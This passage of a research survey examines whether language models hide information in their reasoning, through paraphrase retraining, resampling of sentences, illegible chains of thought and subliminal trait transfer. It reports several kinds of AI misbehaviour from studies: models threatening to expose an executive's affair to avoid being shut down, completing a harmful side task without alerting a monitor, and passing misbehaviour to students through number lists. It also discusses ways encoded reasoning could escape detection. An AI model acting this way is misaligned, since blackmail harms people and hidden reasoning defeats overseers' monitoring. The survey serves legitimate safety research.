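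4. He trained the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, to write the paraphrased reasoning followed by the answer. He trained another copy of the base model on the original scratchpads.
5. Both new models solved MATH problems without help, with one attempt counted per problem and $n=1{,}500$.

Each new model writes all of its own reasoning in the style it learned, so nobody edits its text during the test. If the original wording held something useful that the paraphrases lost, the model trained on paraphrases should do worse.

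It did almost as well, with accuracy about 1.4 percentage points lower, whereas removing the reasoning altogether lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. Roger put the standard error of each accuracy figure at about one point, so the 1.4-point gap could easily be due to chance, although a true gap of three or four points would also be compatible with the data. He considered the result reassuring even on the cautious assumption that paraphrasing had broken only a fifth of any link between the wording and later reasoning.

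### The control experiments

Roger also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase pieces of each scratchpad separately. This made the style less consistent, which should break a code that can survive the same substitutions being made throughout a text. Accuracy was slightly lower than with whole paraphrases. The comparison is uneven because he had not applied the length filter to these versions, but the drop appeared with several base models and he thought it was probably real. The lower accuracy could come from the loss of some remaining code or from the inconsistent style being harder to learn.

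Four weaker base models, given the same training, were much less accurate than the Claude 3.7 base model, but training on originals or paraphrases again made little difference. This is evidence against the idea that only an unusually strong base model could make up for whatever the paraphrases had lost. It is weaker evidence against a code hidden in the originals, because a weak model might be unable to use one even if it was there.

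Word dropout, which deletes words at random, is a cruder way to damage a code. On one of the weaker base models, dropping 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly and dropping 20% lowered it a lot. The loss was about the same for original and paraphrased scratchpads. If only the originals contained a fragile code, accuracy should have fallen more for them. Roger calls the result ambiguous, because a base model has trouble imitating badly damaged text whether or not it contained a code. For the same reason, a drop in accuracy after dropout would by itself be weak evidence of hidden information.

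Training on empty scratchpads gave poor accuracy. This control shows that the problems require reasoning, so the main comparison could detect a drop in accuracy. Such a drop would have been hard to detect on most of Lanham and colleagues' question sets.

The last control trained a model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. That model also did poorly, and in Roger's direct comparison, which used the weaker base model, counting was no better than answering at once. The benefit of the scratchpads therefore did not come merely from extra tokens to compute over. Some later models do gain from counting, so this control would need to be repeated for each new model.

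### What the paraphrases changed

In one of Roger's published examples, the model has to find the cosecant of 330 degrees. It correctly gets −2, then writes "Actually, hang on" and checks the calculation again. The paraphraser replaces this hesitation with "This is wrong", which is false. The model trained on the paraphrases learned from them to write repeatedly that its own steps were wrong.

So the paraphrases damaged some ordinary meaning as well as the wording. This damage should have widened the gap, which makes the small gap more impressive. But if the gap had been large, it would have been hard to tell whether a lost code or these false statements had caused it.

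Paraphrasing left the equations almost unchanged. In a problem about the corners of a rectangle, it kept the same subtractions in the same order. It would therefore not have removed a code hidden in the order of the calculations or in which ones the model chose to write down.

Roger lists incomplete or reversible paraphrasing among the test's weaknesses, since either could leave a code intact. His standardising rules and random word choice were meant to reduce both problems. An unfamiliar style could also lower accuracy when there is no code, so he told the paraphraser to use very common formatting.

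He also describes how the test could miss a code's role in training. Reinforcement learning might have led the original model to use a code that helped it become better at mathematics. Its readable reasoning could have improved as a result, and a model trained on paraphrases would inherit that improvement without needing the code. Roger points out that this would be surprising, because a code useful enough to help the model learn would no longer be needed afterwards.

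### Objections from readers

One commenter asked whether whole paraphrases remove structure. Suppose a model always writes an equation after a numbered list, and the paraphraser turns every numbered list into a bulleted one. The new model could still learn the pattern in its changed form. Roger agreed that this would happen if the paraphraser swapped forms one for one, but said that using bullets for every list, or choosing between bullets and numbers at random, would break the connection. From reading the paraphrases, he thought they standardised a good deal of the formatting, but he did not know exactly how much structure was left. In 2026 researchers addressed this question by testing paraphrasers against planted codes.

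Another reader worried that reasoning could mislead without using a hidden code. A model strongly biased towards an answer might hide its real reason and give plausible arguments for the answer instead. A paraphrase would keep those arguments and their effect. Zaman and Srivastava's experiment with a professor's hint may be an example, because the reasoning carried the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Roger accepted that paraphrasing would not remove hidden reasoning carried by meaning. He guessed that current models did as little of this as of hidden reasoning carried by syntax, but his experiment does not test that.

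Several comments were about the choice of mathematics, and why a model with plenty of room to think would develop a code for solving equations. One commenter thought a code was more likely in a model that had been penalised in training for openly planning to cheat, since such a model has something to hide. Roger thought that case would be more interesting to study, but defended mathematics because reasoning helps there more than almost anywhere else and developers do a great deal of reinforcement learning on it. If English is inefficient for calculation, a model might discover something shorter.

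This is a reasonable defence for a first test, but all his scratchpads came from a setting with a fairly large allowance for reasoning, so they are weaker evidence about a model under pressure to be brief. The same commenter noted that a paraphraser from the same family might already have learned the code and pass it on. Roger said he would be very surprised if Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recognise and preserve a code used by Claude 3.7, but he agreed that other paraphrasers would be worth trying.

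### Anthropic's published tests

Anthropic has since used the procedure on several of its own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the safety reports that the company publishes with its models, includes a version that uses problems from AIME 2025, a difficult American mathematics competition. The later versions are similar:

| Model tested | Scratchpads | Paraphraser | Test problems |
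|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early version | 10,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MATH |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIME 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 4, new instructions | AIME 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9,000 | Claude Sonnet 4, new instructions | Internal mathematics benchmark |

In all four cases the model trained on paraphrases did about as well as the one trained on originals.

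In the Opus 4.5 test, Anthropic also tested an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.5 itself, which did only slightly better than the new model trained on its scratchpads. This comparison matters because about 10,000 examples may be too few to teach a new model the code. Both new models would then lack it and score the same, even if the original model depended on it. Because the snapshot's lead was small, whatever the retraining failed to pass on helped little on these problems. Anthropic suggests that the lead arose because it had cut the final responses in the training data down to the bare answer, but a lost code could also account for some of it.

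Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.6 (2026) describes a better paraphraser, with new instructions that made it copy large chunks of the original less often than the Claude 3.5 version had. This removes some of the doubt about untouched passages. The two new models performed very similarly despite the stronger paraphrasing. Anthropic concludes that most of the information Opus 4.6 uses from its scratchpads on mathematics tasks is "likely human-understandable", whereas it had written "very likely" for Opus 4.5.

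The accuracy figures have limited precision because each is based on only 480 answers, from 16 attempts at each of AIME 2025's 30 problems. If a model solves around 80% of the problems, chance could hide a difference of about five points between two models. Roger had said that a gap of that size in a new model would make him very concerned.

Anthropic tried to keep Opus 4.6's reasoning free of direct pressure during training, but because of a technical error, the reward took account of the scratchpad in fewer than 0.01% of episodes. In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and a disproportionate number occurred late in training. The test was poorly suited to detecting any effect of the error because it used mathematics problems and a snapshot from before the end of training, though an error this small may have had no effect. Anthropic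 thinks the final model would give similar results because it expects a code to develop gradually and took the snapshot after most of the reinforcement learning.

The model also began its reasoning training by imitating scratchpads from earlier Claude models, largely Opus 4.5. Any wording habits that carried information could have come from those scratchpads, and the paraphraser is also a Claude model. Using a paraphraser from another company would address the suspicion that related models share a code.

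Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, reports another "very similar" result. It also warns that a model without encoded reasoning may still leave out information that a monitor would need. Paraphrasing cannot detect such omissions, but a different test in the same document did. Anthropic told models to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Given a lot of time to reason, earlier models mentioned the side task in nearly every attempt, while Mythos Preview often reasoned only about the ordinary task. It completed the side task undetected in roughly 4% to 5% of cases. Opus 4.6 had already moved in this direction on an earlier version of the test, mentioning the side task 26% of the time compared with 74% for Opus 4.5.

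Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, has no section on encoded reasoning. The test would have been particularly useful for them. Anthropic found their reasoning somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon, and technical errors had again exposed the reasoning to the reward in a small fraction of training episodes.

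The company ran other tests instead. In one, the model must obey a rule while reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the model succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78% for Mythos Preview. A model needs some control over its wording to write in a secret code, so the test measures a relevant ability, but it does not show that the model uses such a code.

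Another test used mathematics and physics problems with only a few known solutions. A judge model checked whether the reasoning behind a correct answer stated one of those solutions, and Mythos 5 did about as well as other recent Claude models. Anthropic left out the collection's intervention-based tests because the interventions had changed recent Claude models' behaviour too little for the scores to be informative.

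Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no section on encoded reasoning either. It does include the test of control over reasoning, on which the model was among the most capable Anthropic had tested. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

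## 2025: resampling reasoning and deleting its unreadable parts

Retraining on paraphrases tests a whole chain of thought at once. Researchers who wanted to know which sentence an answer depends on had mostly edited one sentence and let the model continue from there, as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023 when they added mistakes. Macar and colleagues object that a model may ignore or repair a sentence it would not have written, so handwritten edits can understate how much the reasoning matters. They argue that the model should write the replacement text itself.

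Leaving the rest of the chain in place also makes it harder to interpret edits to a single step. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), researchers altered single steps in four ways, including deletion, paraphrase and filler, and kept all the other steps. The outcomes of the four edits were highly correlated. The researchers attributed this to redundancy, since the model could recover the answer from the remaining steps even after they had altered an important one. If paraphrasing a step had as much effect as deleting it here, the more likely explanation is that neither edit did much, although the same result would normally suggest a code in the step's wording.

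### How resampling scores a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided both problems by deleting a chosen sentence and everything after it, then having the model continue from there. They tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, using ten MATH problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem they took one chain of reasoning with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

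To score sentence $S_i$, they kept the sentences before it and let the model continue 100 times, which produced a new sentence $T_i$ and a new ending each time. They also kept $S_i$ itself and let the model continue 100 times from there. If $A'_i$ is the final answer in the first set of runs and $A_i$ the final answer in the second, the score is

$$\text{resampling importance}=D_{\text{KL}}\big[p(A'_i)\,\|\,p(A_i)\big],\qquad D_{\text{KL}}[P\|Q]=\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

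$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical.

Many of the new sentences say much the same as the old one, and those runs reveal little about what would happen without it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. They kept only the runs in which the similarity between $T_i$ and $S_i$ was below 0.8, the median in their data:

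$$\text{counterfactual importance}=D_{\text{KL}}\big[p(A'_i\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A_i)\big]$$

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The right answer is 19, but 20 is tempting, because each base-16 digit normally takes four binary ones. Suppose the model is about to write a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal first. With that sentence in place, 80% of runs end in 19 and 20% in 20. When the model writes the sentence again, 60 of 100 runs propose the conversion in other words, and 80% of those end in 19. The other 40 do something else, and only 30% of those end in 19. Over all 100 runs, then, 60% end in 19, and the resampling importance is

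$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.8}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2}\approx 0.10$$

Using only the 40 runs that differ in meaning gives

$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.8}+0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.2}\approx 0.58$$

These percentages are invented, but the real chain had a similar sentence. The share of correct continuations fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then rose sharply at the thirteenth, where the model began the conversion.

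Forcing the model to answer immediately, as in the early-answering test, misses that turning point because the model has not yet done the conversion. Across the 20 chains, forced answers made calculations look like the most important sentences, while counterfactual importance was higher for plans and expressions of doubt. A calculation may be essential, but if the model nearly always does it once it has a plan, resampling attributes most of the importance to the plan. A smaller model from Meta's Llama family, also trained on R1's reasoning, showed the same pattern.

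The KL score doesn't show whether a sentence made an answer more or less likely. If the sentence had lowered the share of 19s from 80% to 30%, its counterfactual importance would have been 0.53, almost the same as before. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object to this and to the fact that the score can rise when probability shifts among irrelevant answers. Instead, they use the change in the probability of one chosen answer, which they call the step's advantage. In the invented example it is $0.8-0.6=+0.2$.

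Du and colleagues resampled 50 times at every step of several thousand solutions to mathematics problems. They called a step consequential if they were confident that it changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. For a small Qwen model with its extended thinking mode switched off, only 1.8% of steps in one test set were consequential, and these were hard to identify from the text. In one geometry solution, two steps began the same way, but in one the model suspected an error in the problem setup and in the other an error in the coordinates of a point. The first step made no difference to the answer's probability, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

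Even the best of the other language models asked to pick out the consequential steps scored only about a ninth of the maximum that the noise in the data allowed. Models trained for the job reached roughly half of that maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% of it on solutions with right ones. So a sentence that looks like routine checking can be consequential, and a reader cannot reliably identify it by reading. The sentence about coordinates has its effect through its plain meaning, however, so it is not a hidden code.

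### Keeping an idea out of the text

Ideas can return later in the text, so Macar and colleagues resample from the position of the target sentence and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the target. If the match is close enough, they resample again from the position of that match, and so on. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives.

They then calculate a stricter importance score from the runs in which the idea never returns:

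$$\text{importance}^{++}=D_{\text{KL}}\big[p(A'_i\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\ \text{for all}\ j\ge i)\,\|\,p(A_i)\big]$$

They applied both scores to a fictional scenario adapted from published Anthropic research. A model acts as Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm, and learns from the company's email that Kyle, the new technology chief, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 pm. Some models threaten to expose the affair. When a model's reasoning includes a line about putting its own survival first, a reader naturally takes that as the motive.

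For each of four reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 chains that led to blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence. A separate model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage or making a plan.

Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove in all four models, lasting one to four rounds. They scored about 0.001 to 0.003 on the stricter measure, which corresponds to a shift of two to four percentage points in an evenly balanced yes-or-no decision. Comparing two sets of 100 runs of such a decision would give an average score of about 0.01 from sampling error alone, so these scores are best read as no detectable effect. Sentences that made a plan scored higher on the stricter measure, although the ordinary counterfactual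 score had been about the same for every kind of sentence.

The contrast with plans partly results from how the stricter score selects runs. If the target sentence is a plan to threaten Kyle, the runs in which nothing similar ever appears are mostly runs in which the model does not threaten him, so selecting those runs partly selects for the outcome. A model can blackmail Kyle without mentioning its survival, so the low score for self-preservation is more informative than the high score for plans. A separate experiment supports the low score. The researchers inserted self-preservation sentences into the reasoning, and the rate of blackmail hardly changed, whether the sentences were handwritten or resampled.

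Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and do not claim that self-preservation plays no part. The emails about the wipe remain in the prompt, so the model still has information about the threat even when every sentence about survival is removed from its reasoning. The result does show that a sentence can seem central to an argument and have almost no effect on what the model does. A hidden dependency is the reverse case, in which text that seems unimportant has a real effect, and the same measurement could in principle find either.

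### Handwritten and resampled insertions compared

To test their criticism of handwritten edits, the researchers inserted sentences that might discourage the model, such as an expression of doubt, an ethical concern or a suggestion to pause. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy version, they had the model write many candidate sentences at the chosen position and kept those that expressed the intended meaning.

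Off-policy insertions had effects close to zero on the final rate of blackmail. Resampled ones had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence they eliminated blackmail altogether. The researchers also classified what happened in the text immediately around each insertion:

| Setting | Inserted sentence | No effect (%) | Acknowledged (%) | Changed the plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5 | 10.7 | 64.7 |
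| Blackmail | Resampled | 11.4 | 21.1 | 67.4 |
| Whistleblowing | Handwritten | 14.0 | 7.5 | 78.5 |
| Whistleblowing | Resampled | 7.1 | 5.5 | 87.4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | Handwritten | 9.2 | 26.2 | 64.7 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | Resampled | 32.3 | 12.6 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5% of handwritten insertions and 11.4% of resampled ones. For example, it went straight on to discuss Kyle's keycard after the inserted sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this". But handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones (64.7% compared with 67.4%). Since the handwritten ones hardly changed the final outcome, the model must often have returned to its original course later. This is good evidence for the repair half of the complaint.

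It is less clear that resampled sentences work better because the model wrote them. A resampled doubt appears where the model was already inclined to doubt, and it tends to suit the context. For example, after a far-fetched idea about getting hold of Kyle's passcode, the model wrote that the idea was speculative. A general expression of doubt gives the model less to respond to. Likelihood alone does not seem to explain the difference, because insertions that an AI agent composed with access to the model's token probabilities still had less effect than resampled ones.

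The pattern reversed on mathematics problems, where 32.3% of resampled insertions had no local effect, compared with 9.2% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does. If so, their criticism applies less to the 2023 tests, whose most informative results came from algebra.

### Moving reasoning to a prompt without the hint

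Resampling can also show where in a chain an unmentioned influence enters. Macar and colleagues gave the Qwen model from *Thought Anchors* multiple-choice questions, running each 100 times with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer and 100 times without it. They picked 40 questions on which the hint raised how often the model chose that answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they chose one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

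The researchers cut this chain after its first sentence, placed that sentence after the same question without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then three, and so on to the end. The new prompt doesn't include the hint, so the hint can affect the answer only through the moved sentences.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually along the chain, with no single sentence responsible. A model without the hint did not immediately notice anything wrong with the reasoning and reconsider. The researchers call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases a long series of choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. Across all the chains they collected, the word "Wait", which often signals that the model is reconsidering, appeared 30% less often when the model had the hint.

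Zaman and Srivastava had already shown that whole chains could carry the influence of such a hint, and the gradual rise adds a reason a reader might miss it. A reader of a single chain cannot see that a "Wait" is missing, and a paraphraser would have no reason to add one. But the count does not show that the missing second looks caused the wrong answers. Like Zaman and Srivastava's experiment, this one cannot distinguish biased content from a code in the wording.

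A related experiment with job applications offers some evidence that reasoning affects a model's decision mainly through its content. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model decided whether to interview a candidate, and the researchers varied only the name on each résumé to suggest, for example, a Black woman or a White man. They grouped the sentences in the model's reasoning by meaning and resampled to estimate how each group affected the decision. Sentences noting that the only question was whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by up to 7.5 points. For one résumé, sentences noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points.

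The groups of sentences that pushed towards a yes or a no appeared at slightly different rates for the two candidates, in the direction of the bias. In a regression, whether these groups were present accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. That percentage may be too high because the regression did not use resampling, so a sentence that merely announces a decision could be counted as one of its causes.

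Du and colleagues also tested hints, and their results at first seem to show the opposite of a gradual build-up. They gave a small Qwen model stories about everyday conflicts and asked who was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the model's responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% with a hint. In their published example with a hint, the probability of the final answer stayed near 100% from the first step to the last.

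The two results are compatible because the prompts differ. Du and colleagues left the hint in place while they resampled, so the model could return to the hinted answer whatever it had written so far. Macar and colleagues removed the hint, which isolated the effect of the text already written. A chain can therefore carry an influence that has no measurable effect under its original prompt, because the prompt already gives the model the same information. Anyone looking for a hidden dependency would need to resample both with and without the suspected source.

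### Reasoning that people cannot read

All the sentences in these experiments were readable, but some reasoning models also write text that looks like nonsense. Such text seems the most direct place to look for a hidden dependency. Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong post about such text, quote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from OpenAI's o3 model. One of them cites a 2025 paper by Schoen and colleagues in which "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times more often in reasoning than in ordinary web text. Odd words were more common on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, than in tests for scheming.

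The commenters disagree about what these words do. One suspects that o3's writing drifted because nothing in its training rewarded it for writing like a person, and points out that repeating a word several times in a row is inefficient. Another mentions a passage in which a model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before the loop ended. If that repetition helped the model compute anything, it did so very inefficiently.

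A commenter who had worked on the transcripts replied that the extreme repetition seems to come almost entirely from safety training, which OpenAI applied after training the model's capabilities. He wrote that even before that stage, the reasoning drifted far from ordinary English and words took on new meanings. If he is right, the repeated words may be useless, but the reasoning could depend on a familiar word with a new meaning, even though it looks out of place.

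To find out whether the answers depend on the odd words, a researcher would have to remove or replace them and see whether the answers got worse. Word frequencies and transcripts are not enough to show this. Repetition that looks useless could still give the model extra positions at which to compute, as filler does, so one replacement should be meaningless text of the same length.

Jose tried a version of this in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). The paper reported that several models, including DeepSeek's R1, often wrote reasoning that a grading model scored as hard to read. Jose had a model answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, and took the result as evidence that the model made some use of the illegible parts. Jose also drew 100 samples for each of 100 questions to see whether more legible reasoning was more often correct. Overall, legibility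 and accuracy had very little correlation. They were correlated on many individual questions, but positively on some and negatively on others.

The evidence about R1 turned out to be unreliable. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran Jose's code again on the same 100 GPQA questions, with three samples for each. The important change was the company that hosted the model. A higher illegibility score means less readable text:

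| Host | Mean illegibility | Correct (%) | Partly correct (%) | Incorrect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's run) | 4.31 | 36.6 | 23.1 | 40.3 |
| Novita (rerun) | 2.28 | 40.5 | 30.8 | 28.8 |

In the rerun, no chain scored above 5, and nostalgebraist judged that none was meaningfully illegible. In Jose's run, 60 chains had scored at least 7, and 42 of those led to wrong answers. On the questions whose original chains had averaged a score of at least 7, the model answered wrongly 78% of the time with Targon and 48% with Novita. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies served the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so the most likely explanation is that Targon had set it up badly.

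A badly configured server can both garble the text and spoil the answer, so the correctness of the answers does not show whether the garbled text helped or harmed. Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose added that the grading model had given some poor scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. The results for Qwen models may depend less on the host, though Jose was not confident of that.

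Jose's other two findings, that a model uses its illegible reasoning and that legibility is barely correlated with accuracy, can both be true because they rest on different comparisons. The first compares a chain of reasoning with the same chain after its illegible parts are deleted, while the second compares complete chains with one another.

A model might answer a question with 60% accuracy whether it reasons in plain English or in a private shorthand. Legibility would then have no correlation with accuracy, but deleting the shorthand from a chain that relied on it would remove the model's working and might lower its accuracy to 30%. Jose similarly replied to the rerun that illegible reasoning could help a model even if legible reasoning would have helped it more. nostalgebraist agreed, and explained that the rerun was about whether the illegible text helped more than legible text would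 have, not whether it helped more than no text. The first comparison shows whether a developer could insist on readable reasoning without losing much accuracy, while the second is closer to a test for a hidden dependency.

Deletion also has the usual weaknesses of perturbation tests. An illegible passage may contain a formula or an intermediate result that any chemist would recognise, and deleting the passage removes it. The remaining text is full of gaps, so it may be off-distribution.

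Resampling could provide a better test. A researcher would keep the chain up to the point where it becomes illegible, let the model continue from there many times, and use the grader to separate the legible continuations from the illegible ones. Both groups would start from the same text, and the model would have written both. An illegible continuation might still predict a wrong answer without causing it, because a model that has trouble with a problem may write less legibly and also be more likely to fail.

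### Features that resampling misses

Resampling works only if the model writes something different. If the model opens every solution with the same phrase, all 100 continuations will contain it, and the comparison will show no effect even if everything afterwards depends on that phrase. Bogdan and colleagues warn that counterfactual importance also becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten runs differ in meaning from the original. Calculations are more likely than plans or doubts to come out the same each time.

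A step can also score zero even though the answer requires it. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that always evaluates a logical expression correctly. Each intermediate result is necessary, and a different one might have led to a wrong answer. But because the model is certain to produce the right one, writing it down does not change the probability of success. They do not consider this a flaw, because their measure is meant to find the steps at which the outcome was still undecided, but it is a serious limitation for anyone looking for the text that an answer depends on.

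Filtering by meaning creates a different problem, because it can hide information carried by word choice. Suppose a model encodes one bit in its choice between "so" and "thus", and gives a certain answer 80% of the time after "thus" but only 40% of the time after "so". If the original sentence has "thus" and the model picks each word half the time, the unfiltered score is 0.10, as in the example about binary digits. That score reflects the dependency but doesn't show whether it comes from the choice of word or a difference in meaning. Counterfactual importance is less useful here, because its filter treats sentences that differ only in "so" and "thus" as the same and discards the runs that would have revealed the code.

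Reversing the filter would suit this purpose better. A researcher could keep the runs in which the new sentence means the same as the original but is worded differently, and check whether their answers differ from those that follow the original. The model would still have written every version, so the text would not be off-distribution. But embeddings are a rough guide to meaning. Two sentences that differ in one number can have very similar embeddings, so the researcher would need to check that the matched sentences mean the same thing.

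Even then, the test could examine only features of the text that vary between the model's runs. It could examine a choice between synonyms if the model chooses differently from run to run, but not a pattern that appears in every run. Testing such a pattern requires editing the text, by paraphrasing or deleting some of it, and the model may react to how unusual the edited text is.

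## 2025 to 2026: rewriting training data that carries hidden traits

In distillation, a new model trains on another model's output. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can acquire a preference for owls by training only on lists of numbers. The numbers have no visible connection to owls, so this is a clear case of a hidden dependency. Researchers have since shuffled, masked and reworded such data to find out what carries the preference.

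### Learning to love owls from numbers

The experiment uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and is asked to continue number sequences. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt lists five numbers beginning with 192 and 437 and asks for up to ten more, and the teacher answers 654, 823, 571 and so on. A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The student trains on the remaining prompts and answers without ever receiving the instruction. The researchers then ask the student to name its favourite animal.

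*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students of the owl teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model. Cloud and colleagues found that traits also transferred through code and written mathematical reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a teacher to misbehave in many situations, and its students inherited the misbehaviour from number lists, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

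van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the work with a control student that trained on numbers from a model without the instruction. This separates the trait from any general effect of training on numbers. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. A Ministral model of similar size showed almost no effect for any trait.

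A simple classifier trained to distinguish a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The lists could still differ slightly, and a shift too small to detect in one list can add up over the 10,000 lists that a student trains on.

It seems odd that training on numbers could change a preference about animals. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the original paper's theoretical explanation, which assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. In simplified form, let $\delta$ be the small change that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let $J_x$ describe how the model's output on prompt $x$ responds to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J_x\delta$. One training step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's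 outputs changes the student's weights by

$$\Delta=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J_x^{\top}J_x\big]\,\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\|J_x\delta\|^2\ge 0$$

The last quantity cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. This guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from different weights, because $J_x\delta$ then doesn't describe the difference between the two models. The argument also applies only to a teacher whose weights have changed, so it doesn't cover the owl teacher, which only has an instruction in its prompt.

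### Shuffling the numbers

Filtering tests whether the trait depends on the data's visible meaning. To test whether it depends on order, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's answers. This preserved how often each number appeared but removed its original position and its connection to the prompt. Tang and colleagues report that shuffling sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in Qwen and Gemma models. Both groups concluded that the signal lies in the sequence and not in particular numbers.

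*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included a narrower control than this kind of shuffling, which breaks two things at once. The teacher had trained on school mathematics problems, and students that trained only on its number lists got better at mathematics. They improved much less when the researchers shuffled which answer went with which prompt. For this teacher, much of the signal apparently lay in how it responded to each prompt.

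Tang and colleagues got a different result with smaller models. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then built artificial lists by drawing every number independently from those frequencies. Although the lists had no meaningful order and no link to the prompt, they still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models with 160 million parameters, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with about a billion. A fall in transfer after shuffling therefore shows where the signal lies for the teacher tested, but the result may not hold for other teachers.

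### Changing the student's base model

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed through numbers only when teacher and student shared a base model. If the numbers had an ordinary meaning, any capable model should be able to learn the trait from them, so the result suggests that the signal depends on a match between the two models.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) shows the same pattern for a skill, counting letters. A teacher that did this with 97.6% accuracy answered ordinary instructions unrelated to counting. A student from the same base model improved by 16.8 points at the task after training on these answers. A student from another model family, Nemotron, reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

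Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects by training thousands of students under many settings. They counted a student as a success if it gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did:

| Teacher and student | Successful students (%) | Median gain among successes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
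| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14 | 2.5 |

The number of successes in each row is well above chance, so a shared starting point is not necessary. But the median gains without one are very small, even though they exclude the failures. The largest gains between different Pythia models also often came after the student had trained so long that it had become worse at predicting ordinary text.

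Some traits cross between model families more easily. Dong and colleagues instructed a Qwen teacher to identify itself as GPT and filtered all model names out of its answers. After training on 100,000 of these answers, a student from Google's Gemma family ranked GPT first among possible identities for itself. Testing only one student from another family can therefore miss a trait that other students, or the same student with more data, would acquire.

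### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues looked for the signal at particular positions in the text. They took a sequence $y$ written by a teacher with bias $b$ and compared what teachers with other biases would write at each position. A divergence token is one where some other bias $b'$ changes the most likely next token:

$$\arg\max_v\, p_b(v\mid x,y_{<t})\;\neq\;\arg\max_v\, p_{b'}(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

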